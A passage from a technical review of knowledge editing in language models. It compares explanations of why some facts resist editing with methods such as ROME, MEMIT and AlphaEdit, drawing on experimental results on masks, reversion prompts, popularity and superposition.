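The gap also shrank when the edited neurons were those strongly active across all the wordings, rather than every neuron that mattered for some wording. Erasure then scored 0.33 on other wordings for consistent facts and 0.30 for inconsistent ones, and perplexity rose by only 2% and 9%, respectively. Most of the inconsistent facts' apparent resistance to editing came from the choice of neurons.

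## The case that an edit overrides a fact wherever it is stored

If an edit writes a strong enough signal for the new answer, it may not matter how many layers supply the old one. Hase and colleagues suggested this in 2023 to explain why edits succeeded even at layers where, according to causal tracing, the model did not store the fact. They had used ROME at nine layers of GPT-J, from the first to the last, and its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer but the last.

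They proposed that editing one layer can override the information that five or ten other layers build up, whether those layers come before or after it. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, tracing picks out the layers the model happened to use, and an editor could use others just as well.

Hase and colleagues saw a reason to doubt this. Rearranging a transformer's layers makes it work much worse, because each layer needs the right information from earlier ones. So it should matter where new information enters the residual stream. They left the question for others to investigate.

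If an edit only overrides a fact, how widely the fact is stored should not affect how hard it is to edit. The earlier toy example is consistent with this, since both facts needed the same change in the edited layer's output, but it put no limit on the size of the edit. The override explanation therefore needs evidence that real edits write signals strong enough to override the old fact, and that the old fact is still stored in the model.

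### Random places can work as well as chosen ones

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much location matters when an intervention is as strong as possible. They studied truthfulness, which is a general tendency and not a stored fact, in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

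An earlier method for making this model more truthful trains a classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. It then picks the 16 heads whose classifiers are most accurate and adds a fixed vector to each one's output. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, editing those 16 heads worked far better than editing random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect. This result suggests that truthfulness is localized in the chosen heads.

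They then replaced the fixed vector with a change learned from thousands of pairs of true and false answers, still confined to 16 heads. Changing the chosen heads now improved the model about as much as training all the heads, but in many cases changing the random ones did too. They also tried 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time, and five of them matched the result of training all the heads. The classifier had not done well on any of those five.

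So the large effect of location almost disappeared once the crude intervention was replaced with one close to optimal. ROME also optimises the vector it writes, which may be why it works at almost every layer of GPT-J. The analogy is loose, though, because making a model more truthful doesn't require replacing one specific answer, as editing a fact does.

### One mask for thousands of edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues looked for signs of overriding in the edited weights. They reasoned that if ROME and MEMIT suppress every old fact in the same way, edits to all sorts of facts should depend on the same small set of weights, and removing those weights should bring the old answers back.

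They made 3,000 separate ROME edits to CounterFact facts from ten relations and kept the edited matrix from each. Then they trained a single mask, a grid of zeros and ones with the same dimensions as the matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask, entry by entry, sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A zeroed weight doesn't return to its value before the edit, so the mask removes part of the original layer along with part of the edit.

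During training, each fact went through the model with its own edited matrix and the shared mask, and only the mask changed. The training minimised

$$\beta D + \max(0,\; S - 0.1) + \max(0,\; 3 - M).$$

- $D$ measures how far the masked model's output probabilities are from those of the unedited model, and $\beta$ sets how much this counts.
- $S$ is the share of the layer's weights that the mask removes. The penalty applies only above 10%.
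- $M = \log P(o \mid s, r) - \log P(o^* \mid s, r)$ is the old answer's lead over the new one in the masked model. The penalty applies until the old answer is about 20 times as probable.

Holmov and colleagues let the mask's entries take values between 0 and 1 during training and rounded them at the end. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once and trained a mask on only the last edited layer. They tested each mask on edits not used in its training, 1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT.

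| | Weights removed from the masked layer | Old answer ahead, training edits | Old answer ahead, unseen edits | Same top answer as the unedited model, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
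| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the old answer was ahead in only 0.2% of the ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. On ten relations it was not trained on, the mask still reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2. ROME had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask brought it back down to 25.7.

ROME adds an update to the old matrix, so anyone who knows the update can subtract it and recover the old model exactly. Being able to reverse an edit is therefore not very informative by itself. However, a mask trained on some facts also works on others, which shows that edits about different subjects depend on many of the same weights. Only 18% of the weights the mask removes had large updates. The removed weights are instead concentrated in particular numbers in the layer's output. For one of the 1,600 output numbers in GPT-2 XL, the mask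 removes 74.6% of the weights, while for most it removes fewer than 10%.

Another way to find what edits share is to break the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) builds on the finding that the edited information lies mainly in the largest pieces. Its method reverses chosen edits by shrinking entries in those pieces and leaving the rest unchanged.

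Neither approach shows where the old fact survives. It could be in other layers, which would fit the override explanation, or in the part of the edited matrix that the mask keeps. The edit would be overriding storage elsewhere in the network only in the first case.

### How the new answer wins

Editing can make a model assign a much higher probability to the new answer than it originally assigned to the old one. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, while the new answers averaged 0.87 after ROME edits and 0.61 after MEMIT edits. The increase is partly by design, since ROME optimises for the new answer's probability. LLaMA-3.2 also showed a rise, but both of its averages were below 0.001, so it is hard to say how dominant the new answers were there.

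Holmov and colleagues then measured how much each layer's attention and MLP parts added to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer contributed 4.55 to the new answer, 35 times the 0.13 it had contributed to the original answer before editing. Attention contributions rose sharply in the layers that followed. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, and attention contributions surged much later, at layers 19 to 21. MEMIT made smaller changes at each edited layer but produced a similar surge in later layers.

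The later MLP layers in both models behaved much as they had before the edit. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask, the attention surge disappeared. They concluded that an edit works by "overattention", in which later layers attend too much to the edited signal and the original fact does not reach the output.

This may overstate the role of attention. If an edit puts far more "Rome" into the vector at "Tower", the heads that read it will pass on more "Rome" even if they attend to that token no more than before. Measuring what the heads add to the score can't distinguish this effect from increased attention. Either way, the signal starts in the edited MLP layer and reaches the output largely through attention.

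Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. They compared successful and failed edits for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that states the new fact in the prompt. In all four, attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to promoting the new answer. But MLP layers helped attention suppress the old answer, which fits poorly with the idea that later MLP layers behave as they did before the edit.

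In a final test, Holmov and colleagues ran ROME with the mask already active, so that the edit could not use the masked weights. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so ROME clearly depends on those weights when it edits that layer. However, the test didn't try other layers, and ROME's success across nearly all of GPT-J's layers suggests that editing another one might have worked. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every successful edit needs the same mechanism.

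### Bringing the old answer back

An edited model can return to the old answer without any further change to its weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if it works on the usual prompt but fails when certain text comes first. In the paper's example, an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" correctly, but goes back to Biden if the prompt opens with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

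Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of opening: a question like this one, a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, and the old answer repeated several times. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, ROME edits reverted in 38%, 55% and 62% of these tests, in that order, and AlphaEdit edits in 35%, 73% and 68%. Both methods scored 100% on the plain prompts. The reversion rates don't apply to edits in general, because they built the test set from openings that had already made some edited model revert.

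To find the cause, they ran the edited model with and without the opening and copied vectors from one run into the other. Two parts of the network mattered:

- **The subject's last token in the early layers.** The opening weakened the new answer here, but it did not bring the old one back. The old answer still ranked below the new one.
- **The final token in the later layers.** Copying the vector here was enough to make the old answer more probable than the new one. Certain attention heads in these layers were adding the old answer.

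When Xie and colleagues switched off those heads in a ROME-edited LLaMA3-8B, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. So the heads account for only part of the reversion.

Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads contain the original knowledge. But all three openings are about the old answer, and two of them state it outright, so the late heads could be copying "Biden" from the prompt. If so, the reversion isn't evidence about what survives in the weights. A useful control would repeat the test with a third name that was never the answer. If the model switched to that name just as readily, copying would be the better explanation.

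Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, avoided this problem by using the same prefix for every fact, made of 16 vectors placed before the prompt. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, so it could not contain the test answers. Across five editing methods and three models, the edited model with the prefix gave the same top answer as the unedited model for 80% of the test facts. The figure was about 73% with a shared mask, which they retrained for comparison, and 49% even with a prefix made of ordinary text tokens.

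This is much better evidence that the old facts survive, but the same prefixes also improved recall in unedited models, from 36% to 55% on average. Some of the recovery may therefore come from a general boost to factual recall, which could help an answer that the edit had weakened as well as one it had left intact.

Baser and colleagues also found that, in models edited with MEMIT, the prefix changes the key at the subject's last token so that it matches the edit less well. The update's contribution fell by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. But it fell by similar amounts for the facts that the prefix failed to recover, so something else must determine whether the old answer returns.

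Spread is one candidate, and the toy example helps to show when it would matter. The old answer starts with a lead of 9 units, and the edit changes the edited layer's output by −10. Suppose a new prompt lets through only a fraction $f$ of that change and leaves everything else as it was. The old answer's lead is then

$$9 - 10f,$$

whether the fact is concentrated or spread. The old answer returns in both cases once $f$ falls below 0.9. With $f = 0.18$, as in GPT-2 XL, it leads by 7.2 units.

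The earlier calculation about rewordings gave a different result because it weakened the edited layer's whole output, including its original contribution to the old answer. How widely a fact is stored affects how easily the old answer returns only if the prompt weakens that original contribution along with the update. Baser and colleagues measured only the update, so their results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

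### Facts that follow from the edited one

If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. If the edit overrides "Paris" on only one kind of prompt, the model might still output "France" when prompted for the tower's country. Two datasets test whether edits carry over to such consequences. RippleEdits covers several kinds of consequence, and MQuAKE contains questions that require combining two or more facts.

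The questions come in two main forms. A follow-on question asks for a further fact about the new answer, such as which country contains the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. An indirect question asks for the new answer without naming the edited subject, such as which city contains the most famous tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company. Cao and colleagues tested both forms on 120 edits from RippleEdits. The figures are the share of correct answers.

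| | Edited prompt | Follow-on questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| ROME, LLaMA2-7B | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA2-7B | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Holmov and colleagues argue that suppression explains such failures, because the original facts remain and the edit only prevents the model from retrieving them. Some of the failures may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model stores "the Eiffel Tower is in France" as a separate fact that an edit to the tower's city would not change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that edits related facts together. On 200 MQuAKE cases with LLaMA3-8B, its score was 9.4% higher (relative) than that of the best competing method, and 15.8% higher on chains of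 four facts. The gain is compatible with either explanation.

Models are also poor at chaining facts that no one has edited. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 213 follow-on questions from MQuAKE. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, they chained their original facts correctly only 51% to 54% of the time. They scored about 30% after fine-tuning on the new facts, but 46% to 53% after AlphaEdit edits, almost as well as with their original facts.

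Shi traced the difference to the vector at the end of the phrase "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands", which the model has to use from the middle layers onward to name the country in the second step. After fine-tuning, that vector often still represented the old city. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, it was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, compared with 23% before the edit. When Shi replaced it with the model's own representation of the new entity, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%.

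AlphaEdit writes the new fact into early MLP layers at the subject, so later layers are more likely to read the new entity. Its vector was closer to the new entity in 68% of the layers where the second step reads. Fine-tuning and AlphaEdit can both produce the right answer to the edited prompt, but they leave different information for the rest of the network to use. Where the new fact enters therefore seems to matter for follow-on questions, which is a problem for a strict version of the override explanation.

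Shi also proposed a training method, LEGIBLE, that makes the vector at the end of such a phrase match the model's representation of the new entity. It raised accuracy on the follow-on questions to between 62% and 71%, higher than the models achieved with their original facts. The old answer therefore doesn't have to prevent a model from using a new one, provided the edit changes the input to the second step.

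Even AlphaEdit answered only 2% to 12% of questions that implied the edited subject without naming it. The key computed at the subject's name triggers the edit, and these questions lack that name. The model may identify the Eiffel Tower as the subject only after the early layers, which contain the edit, have already run at that position.

How widely a fact is stored could affect the model's answer here. If the subject becomes clear only in the middle layers, any answer has to come from later layers. If those layers hold copies of the old fact, the model should output "Paris". If the fact is stored only in early layers, it should be unavailable, and the model should give no consistent answer. To check this, researchers would have to count wrong answers that repeat the old fact separately from other wrong answers, and compare the counts for facts known to differ in how widely they are stored.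 The accuracy scores for these tests don't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

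## The case that difficulty depends on the fact's content and familiarity

An editor could change a model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome or to the Moon. Both edits replace the same answer, so if the Moon edit is harder, the reason can't be how widely the model stores that answer. Difficulty may instead depend on the fact's content and familiarity, and on the new answer.

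### How improbable the new answer is

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, measured how improbable a model finds the new answer before the edit. They called this its perplexingness:

$$\text{perplexingness} = -\log P(o^* \mid s, r).$$

A new answer with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexingness of 4.6, and one with a probability of 0.00001 has a perplexingness of 11.5. After each edit, they calculated the same quantity again, $-\log P'(o^* \mid s, r)$, to measure how far the edit had failed. For each of three models, they used 2,000 CounterFact records and four editing methods: fine-tuning one layer, LoRA (which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices), ROME and MEMIT. The table shows how strongly perplexingness correlated with failure.

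| | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

All twelve correlations are statistically significant, but they vary greatly in size. Perplexingness accounts for 41% of the variance in failure with MEMIT on GPT-2 Large, and for less than 1% with ROME or MEMIT on GPT-J.

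Even the larger correlations don't show that edits have less effect on improbable answers. Suppose every edit raised the new answer's log-probability by 4 units. An answer that started at a probability of 0.01 would finish at about 0.55, while one that started at 0.00001 would finish at about 0.0005. Perplexingness would then predict failure perfectly, but only because the less probable answers started lower. A method that keeps optimising until the new answer is probable should reduce this problem, which may be why ROME and MEMIT show almost no correlation on GPT-J.

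Ge and colleagues also built a dataset, HierarchyData, to test whether abstract facts are harder to edit than specific ones. It contains 198 facts, two from each of 99 chains such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. In this example, one edit makes a British Shorthair a kind of dog, and the other makes a cat a kind of plant.

The abstract edits were more perplexing in all three models. They were also harder to make with MEMIT in both GPT-2 models and with ROME in GPT-2 XL. GPT-J showed no such difference in difficulty, and with fine-tuning and LoRA the abstract edits to the GPT-2 models were, if anything, easier. That last result is odd because perplexingness correlated with failure at 0.86 or more in those four cases. Something else about the abstract facts must have offset their higher perplexingness.

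*Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) reused these facts to compare edits to different parts of the network. Edits worked best when they could change the whole network, less well when confined to the part outside the circuit (the subnetwork that the model relies on for a task), and worst when confined to the circuit. The same gap between the circuit and the rest of the network appeared for a grammatical task, matching determiners to nouns, so it may have little to do with stored facts. It may therefore be only weak evidence that knowledge is hardest to change where the model stores it.

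An improbable new answer may also do more damage to unrelated answers, as well as being harder to write in. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) trained models on short texts with an unexpected keyword, such as the colour "vermilion", and checked whether the word then turned up in unrelated answers. The keyword's probability before training predicted this spillover better than the other measurements taken at that point, and the spillover occurred mainly with keywords whose probability was below about 0.001.

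Edits that involve unfamiliar terms may be less durable. In examples that *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined by hand, the edits that later training erased tended to involve rare terms, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. After losing the edit, the model often gave a more common word of a similar kind instead of returning to its pre-edit answer.

### How well the model knows the old answer

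Ge and colleagues found no significant correlation between the old answer's probability and the success of an edit, though we might expect edits to fail more often when the model is confident of the old answer. They give no figures for this result.

One possible reason is that the old answer's probability, $P(o \mid s, r)$, varies too little to matter. The edit has to overcome the old answer's lead over the new one, which equals $\log P(o \mid s, r)$ plus the perplexingness. For facts the model knows well, $P(o \mid s, r)$ might range from 0.5 to 1, which changes the lead by only 0.7 units. The new answer's probability, which determines the perplexingness, can vary by a factor of thousands, changing the lead by 7 units or more. Perplexingness would then account for nearly all the differences between facts.

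However, the sample included many facts that the models could not recall. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, found that GPT-J could recall only 48% of CounterFact's facts and GPT-2 XL only 35%, even with worked examples in the prompt. For the rest, the models may have had no firm answer for an edit to overcome. The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence that familiarity makes no difference.

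Studies that put the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, do find that a strong old answer makes the model less likely to give the new one. *LMEnt* (2025) used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" at successive stages of a model's training. Early in training, the model gave the new answer 58% to 78% of the time. After about one pass through the training data, it stuck to the old answer much more when the subject and that answer often occurred together. It was also less likely to give the new answer when the subject often occurred with the new answer. This is the opposite of what perplexingness would lead us to expect, if answers that often occur with a subject are also more probable.

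*Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (2024) attributes such failures to either too much confidence in the old answer or too little in the new one. The two answers' scores can be close. In one case, the new answer, "English", scored 0.516 units below the old one, "French", so the old answer was still about 1.7 times as probable.

In *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited model weights to test whether a fact's familiarity affects how often edits succeed. They took questions about current events from the RealTimeQA dataset and counted a fact as known if the model could already produce the target answer. Separately, they sorted the facts into famous and unfamous ones by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The table gives the share of edits that succeeded.

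| | Known | Unknown | Famous | Unfamous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Unknown facts were 4 to 7 percentage points easier to edit in every comparison, including those with fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues conclude that replacing a firmly stored fact is harder than adding a missing one.

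The paper's definition of "known" makes this result hard to interpret. If a model can already give the target answer, editing it to give that answer overwrites nothing. The conclusion therefore requires that the researchers changed the known facts to something else, but the paper doesn't say what. If they did, the two groups of facts also differed in their new answers, and that difference could explain the gap.

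A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the fact stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that models encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recall them less reliably, so some of the "unknown" facts may already have been in the weights.

### Facts that can change

The kind of fact may affect how hard it is to change, even when the model knows the fact well. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) compared facts that change over time, such as the team a footballer plays for, with facts that don't, such as a person's birthplace. It used only facts that the model answered correctly and with high confidence, asked the model to imagine that a fact was different, and checked whether the model used the new answer.

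Llama-2 accepted changes to 73% of the changeable facts, compared with 57% of the fixed facts that have a single right answer. Four of the other five models also accepted changes to changeable facts more often, and the exception was the original LLaMA. The pattern generally held among the most frequently mentioned entities too, so frequency alone doesn't explain it.

If weight edits behave the same way, the rarity of athletes switching sports might help explain why their sports are so hard to edit. But Fierro and colleagues changed only the prompt. A model may more readily respond as if a footballer had joined a new club because such moves are common in its training data, which is weak evidence of how easily an editor could change the weights.

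### Are popular facts easier or harder to edit?

Pan and colleagues found that famous facts were easier to edit than unfamous ones, by 5 to 9 points. They suggest that models store famous facts in clearer and more localizable memories. If so, this would be an example of more widely stored facts being harder to edit. But they didn't measure where, or how widely, the models stored any of these facts.

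Pan and colleagues found that facts about famous subjects were easier to edit but known facts were harder, even though a model should know more about famous subjects. They did not compare famous and non-famous subjects within the known group, so we can't tell whether fame makes a known fact easier to change.

Ma and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about popularity. They sorted CounterFact's facts by the subject's monthly page views, its number of links in Wikidata (a public database of facts), and the number of two-step Wikidata paths between the subject and the object. On the edited prompts, ROME and MEMIT succeeded almost as often for popular facts as for obscure ones. On reworded prompts, success for the most popular facts fell below average by about 14, 21 and 9 points for ROME on the three measures, and by about 11, 13 and 7 points for MEMIT.

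A study of medical facts also conflicts with this result. Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, counted how many documents in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, mention both a fact's subject and its object. With ROME, success on the edited prompts was about 98% whether the pair was rare or common, but success on rewordings rose from 68.4% for pairs in fewer than 10 documents to 72.5% for those in at least 1,000.

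| | Pan and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Current events | CounterFact | Medicine |
| Measure of popularity | Subject's page views | Page views, links and paths | Documents with both subject and object |
| New answer | Unclear for known facts | False | True |
| Popular facts on edited prompts | Easier (overall success rate) | Slightly harder | About the same |
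| Popular facts on rewordings | No separate figure | Much harder | Slightly easier |

These results may conflict less than they appear to. Pan and colleagues report one overall success rate, whereas Ma and colleagues found that popularity made a large difference only on reworded prompts. An edit to a popular fact could therefore do well in the first study and poorly in the second.

Whether the new answer is true probably matters more. In CounterFact, the new answer is false, so the text that made the fact popular supports the answer the editor wants to remove. In the medical study, the new answer is true, and that kind of text supports it. Familiarity could therefore hinder the first kind of edit and help the second. For example, if a model was trained on thousands of statements that insulin treats diabetes, that training would support an edit that inserts this fact and work against one that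 replaces insulin with something else.

The datasets also differ in ways that have little to do with popularity. Because models recall popular facts somewhat better, they may have lacked an old answer to revert to on reworded prompts for more of CounterFact's obscure facts. In the medical data, 90.4% of the rare facts belong to questions with several right answers, such as which diseases hypertension is associated with. Before editing, frequency made almost no difference to scores on facts with a single right answer. The rare facts may therefore have scored lower partly because their questions had several reasonable answers.

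Finally, "popular" can mean different things. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three measures of popularity for 35,868 entities: page views, mentions in Wikipedia text, and the number of facts in their dataset that have the entity as the answer. The correlations between them were only 0.26 to 0.41. ESPN, for example, was the answer to at least 15 facts but appeared only once in their sample of Wikipedia. Different definitions can't explain the whole conflict, though, because Pan and Ma both used the subject's page views and got different results.

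Edits to popular facts carry over poorly to rewordings, possibly because the keys that ROME and MEMIT use change more with the wording when the subject is popular. A reworded prompt would then match the edit less well. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) found that activations inside MLP layers, which include these keys, were less alike across different wordings of a question when the question was popular. To confirm the explanation, researchers would need to measure the keys at the subject's last token.

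Popular facts aren't always resistant to change. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on false facts, the models began to get some other questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. In all four models, this happened more often when the correct answer was a popular entity. A popular fact may therefore be easy to damage by accident even if it is hard to replace with a chosen answer.

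### Hard words within an answer

When the new answer is a sentence or a paragraph, some parts of it may be harder to edit than others. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *DynEdit*, measured how uncertain the unedited model was at each position in the new text. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability that it gives to token $v$ at position $t$, having read the correct text up to that point, then the entropy there is

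$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v).$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the model spreads probability over more tokens. Fu and colleagues found that edited models reproduced the new text less accurately around high-entropy tokens. These were mostly names, nouns, verbs and other content words, while words such as prepositions had low entropy.

Their method gives more editing steps to high-entropy passages and more weight to high-entropy tokens. On long answers in Llama-3-8B, it scored 91.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target text, compared with 77.9 for a method that moves through the answer in equal steps.

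Entropy and perplexingness can rank two edits in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among 100 other cities, including Rome. The entropy is only about 0.1, but the perplexingness of "Rome" is 9.2. If the model instead gives 100 cities, including Rome, an equal probability, both are 4.6. The first edit should be harder if difficulty rises with perplexingness, and the second should be harder if it rises with entropy. Fu and colleagues' result may therefore hold for long answers full of new details but not for a single fact that the model already predicts with high probability.

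The text before a token can also make it look easier to learn than it is. Methods for editing in long passages usually train the model to predict each token from the correct text before it. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that later sentences appeared easier to predict, though they also contained new information. This also happened when the sentences were shuffled, so the later ones weren't simply easier. Without the passage in its context, the edited model had particular trouble recalling the later facts. *DynEdit* also calculates entropy from the correct preceding text, so it may underestimate how hard these facts are to learn.

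Even a short answer may contain several tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) edited models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. A version of MEMIT often failed on popular entities from RippleEdits, mainly because most of their names were several tokens long. Researchers who ignored answer length could mistake this for an effect of popularity.

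### How these variables could distort the evidence on spread

Any of these variables could make widely stored facts look harder or easier to edit than they are, but only if it is related to both how widely a fact is stored and how hard the fact is to edit.

| | Popular facts are harder to edit | Popular facts are easier to edit |
|---|---|---|
| Models store popular facts in more layers | Exaggerates the effect of spread | Hides the effect of spread |
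| Models store popular facts in fewer layers | Hides the effect of spread | Exaggerates the effect of spread |

For false replacements tested on reworded prompts, Ma and colleagues' results point to the left-hand column, while Pan and colleagues' point to the right-hand column. None of these studies shows which row is correct.

Some evidence suggests that frequency affects how models represent facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) found that a simple linear calculation is more likely to turn the model's vector for a subject into one for the object when the two often occur together in the training data. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) removed parts of the weights that had relatively little effect on the model's overall error, and found that facts from more frequent relations were damaged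 less. The ranking by frequency was only approximate, however, and neither study counted the layers in which a model stores a fact.

Familiarity could also bias the comparison in either direction. If a model learned a fact from many different phrasings, it might store the fact in more places, and the old answer might also be harder to replace. Widely stored facts would then look hard to edit even if spread had no effect. But if the best-learned facts are the consistent ones, as Chen and colleagues speculated, they may be stored in fewer layers and still be hard to edit because they are familiar. That could hide a real effect of spread.

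Perplexingness can introduce the same bias as familiarity, even though it describes the new answer and spread describes the old one. Choosing new answers at random would not remove this bias, because the old and new answers compete for the same total probability. If the old answer rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and all the others shrink in proportion, the perplexingness of every possible new answer increases by $\log 50$, or about 3.9. Answer length could exaggerate the effect of spread if models use more layers to recall longer answers, though there is no direct evidence that they do.

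Comparing only equally popular facts could hide part of the effect of spread. Pan and colleagues suggest that famous facts are easier to edit because models store them in fewer places. If they are right, some of the difference in difficulty between famous and obscure facts comes from spread, and matching the facts for popularity would remove it from the comparison.

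## The case that overlap with other facts makes editing hard

An MLP layer stores many facts in the same matrix, so an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome can also change the model's answers about the Louvre. This suggests another explanation, in which the difficulty of editing a fact depends on how much it shares directions with other facts, not on how many layers store it. A fact stored in one layer, where it shares directions with many others, could then be harder to edit without changing other facts than one spread over nine layers with little overlap.

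An edit may fail to produce the new answer, or it may produce the new answer but damage other facts. Overlap directly explains the damage, but it explains the failure to produce the new answer only for some editing methods.

### How an edit to one fact reaches another

If we multiply ROME's update by a second fact's key $k'$ and write out $\Lambda$ in full, we get the change in that fact's value:

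$$(W' - W)k' = (v_* - Wk_*) \times \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The first factor is the change the edit makes to its own subject's value. The second factor, the overlap ratio, is the share of that change that the second fact receives. The ratio is 1 if the two keys are identical and 0 if they are at right angles after the reweighting by $C^{-1}$. It can also be negative, in which case the edit moves the second fact's value in the opposite direction.

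In the earlier example with two-number keys, the ratio was 0.2 for the Louvre and 0.8 for the Champs-Élysées, which is why, of the two, only the answer for the Champs-Élysées changed to Rome. The ratio also depends on which fact we edit. Editing the Louvre instead would pass the whole change on to the Eiffel Tower, a ratio of 1.

Suppose an edit shifts the layer's output for the Eiffel Tower by 10 units, from "Paris" towards "Rome". The table shows what happens to another Paris landmark.

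| | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" | 0 | −3 |
| Final lead if it was 2 units | 2 | −1 |
| Final lead if it was 5 units | 5 | 2 |

With a ratio of 0.3, the model's answer for the landmark changes to Rome if the old answer had a small lead, but not if it had a large one. The edit to the Eiffel Tower itself works equally well in both columns, because ROME makes $W'k_*$ equal $v_*$ whatever the other keys are. The number of layers that store a fact doesn't appear in the formula, so it could matter only by changing the size of the gap or the second fact's lead.

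### How much facts overlap in real models

Hu, Cao and colleagues (*Knowledge in Superposition*, 2025) derived the same ratio and measured it in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Hu and colleagues took 128 CounterFact facts that all the models completed correctly, recorded the key at the last subject token in every layer, and calculated the ratio for every pair of facts.

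Overlap appeared in every layer of every model tested. Most ratios were close to zero, but a few were large. A typical edit should therefore barely affect most other facts and strongly affect a few.

In larger models from the same family, the ratios clustered more tightly around zero relative to their extremes. Hu and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is high when most values are near the average and a few are far from it. They concluded that larger models store facts with less superposition, and that later layers have more superposition than earlier ones. But kurtosis describes only the shape of a distribution. Halving every ratio would halve the interference but leave the kurtosis unchanged, so kurtosis doesn't measure how much less damage an edit would do in a larger model.

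The pairs with the most overlap were often related. In the first layer of GPT-J, the ratio was 1.00 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, who were both native Russian speakers. Hu and colleagues predict that editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1 also had a ratio of 1.00, although different companies make them.

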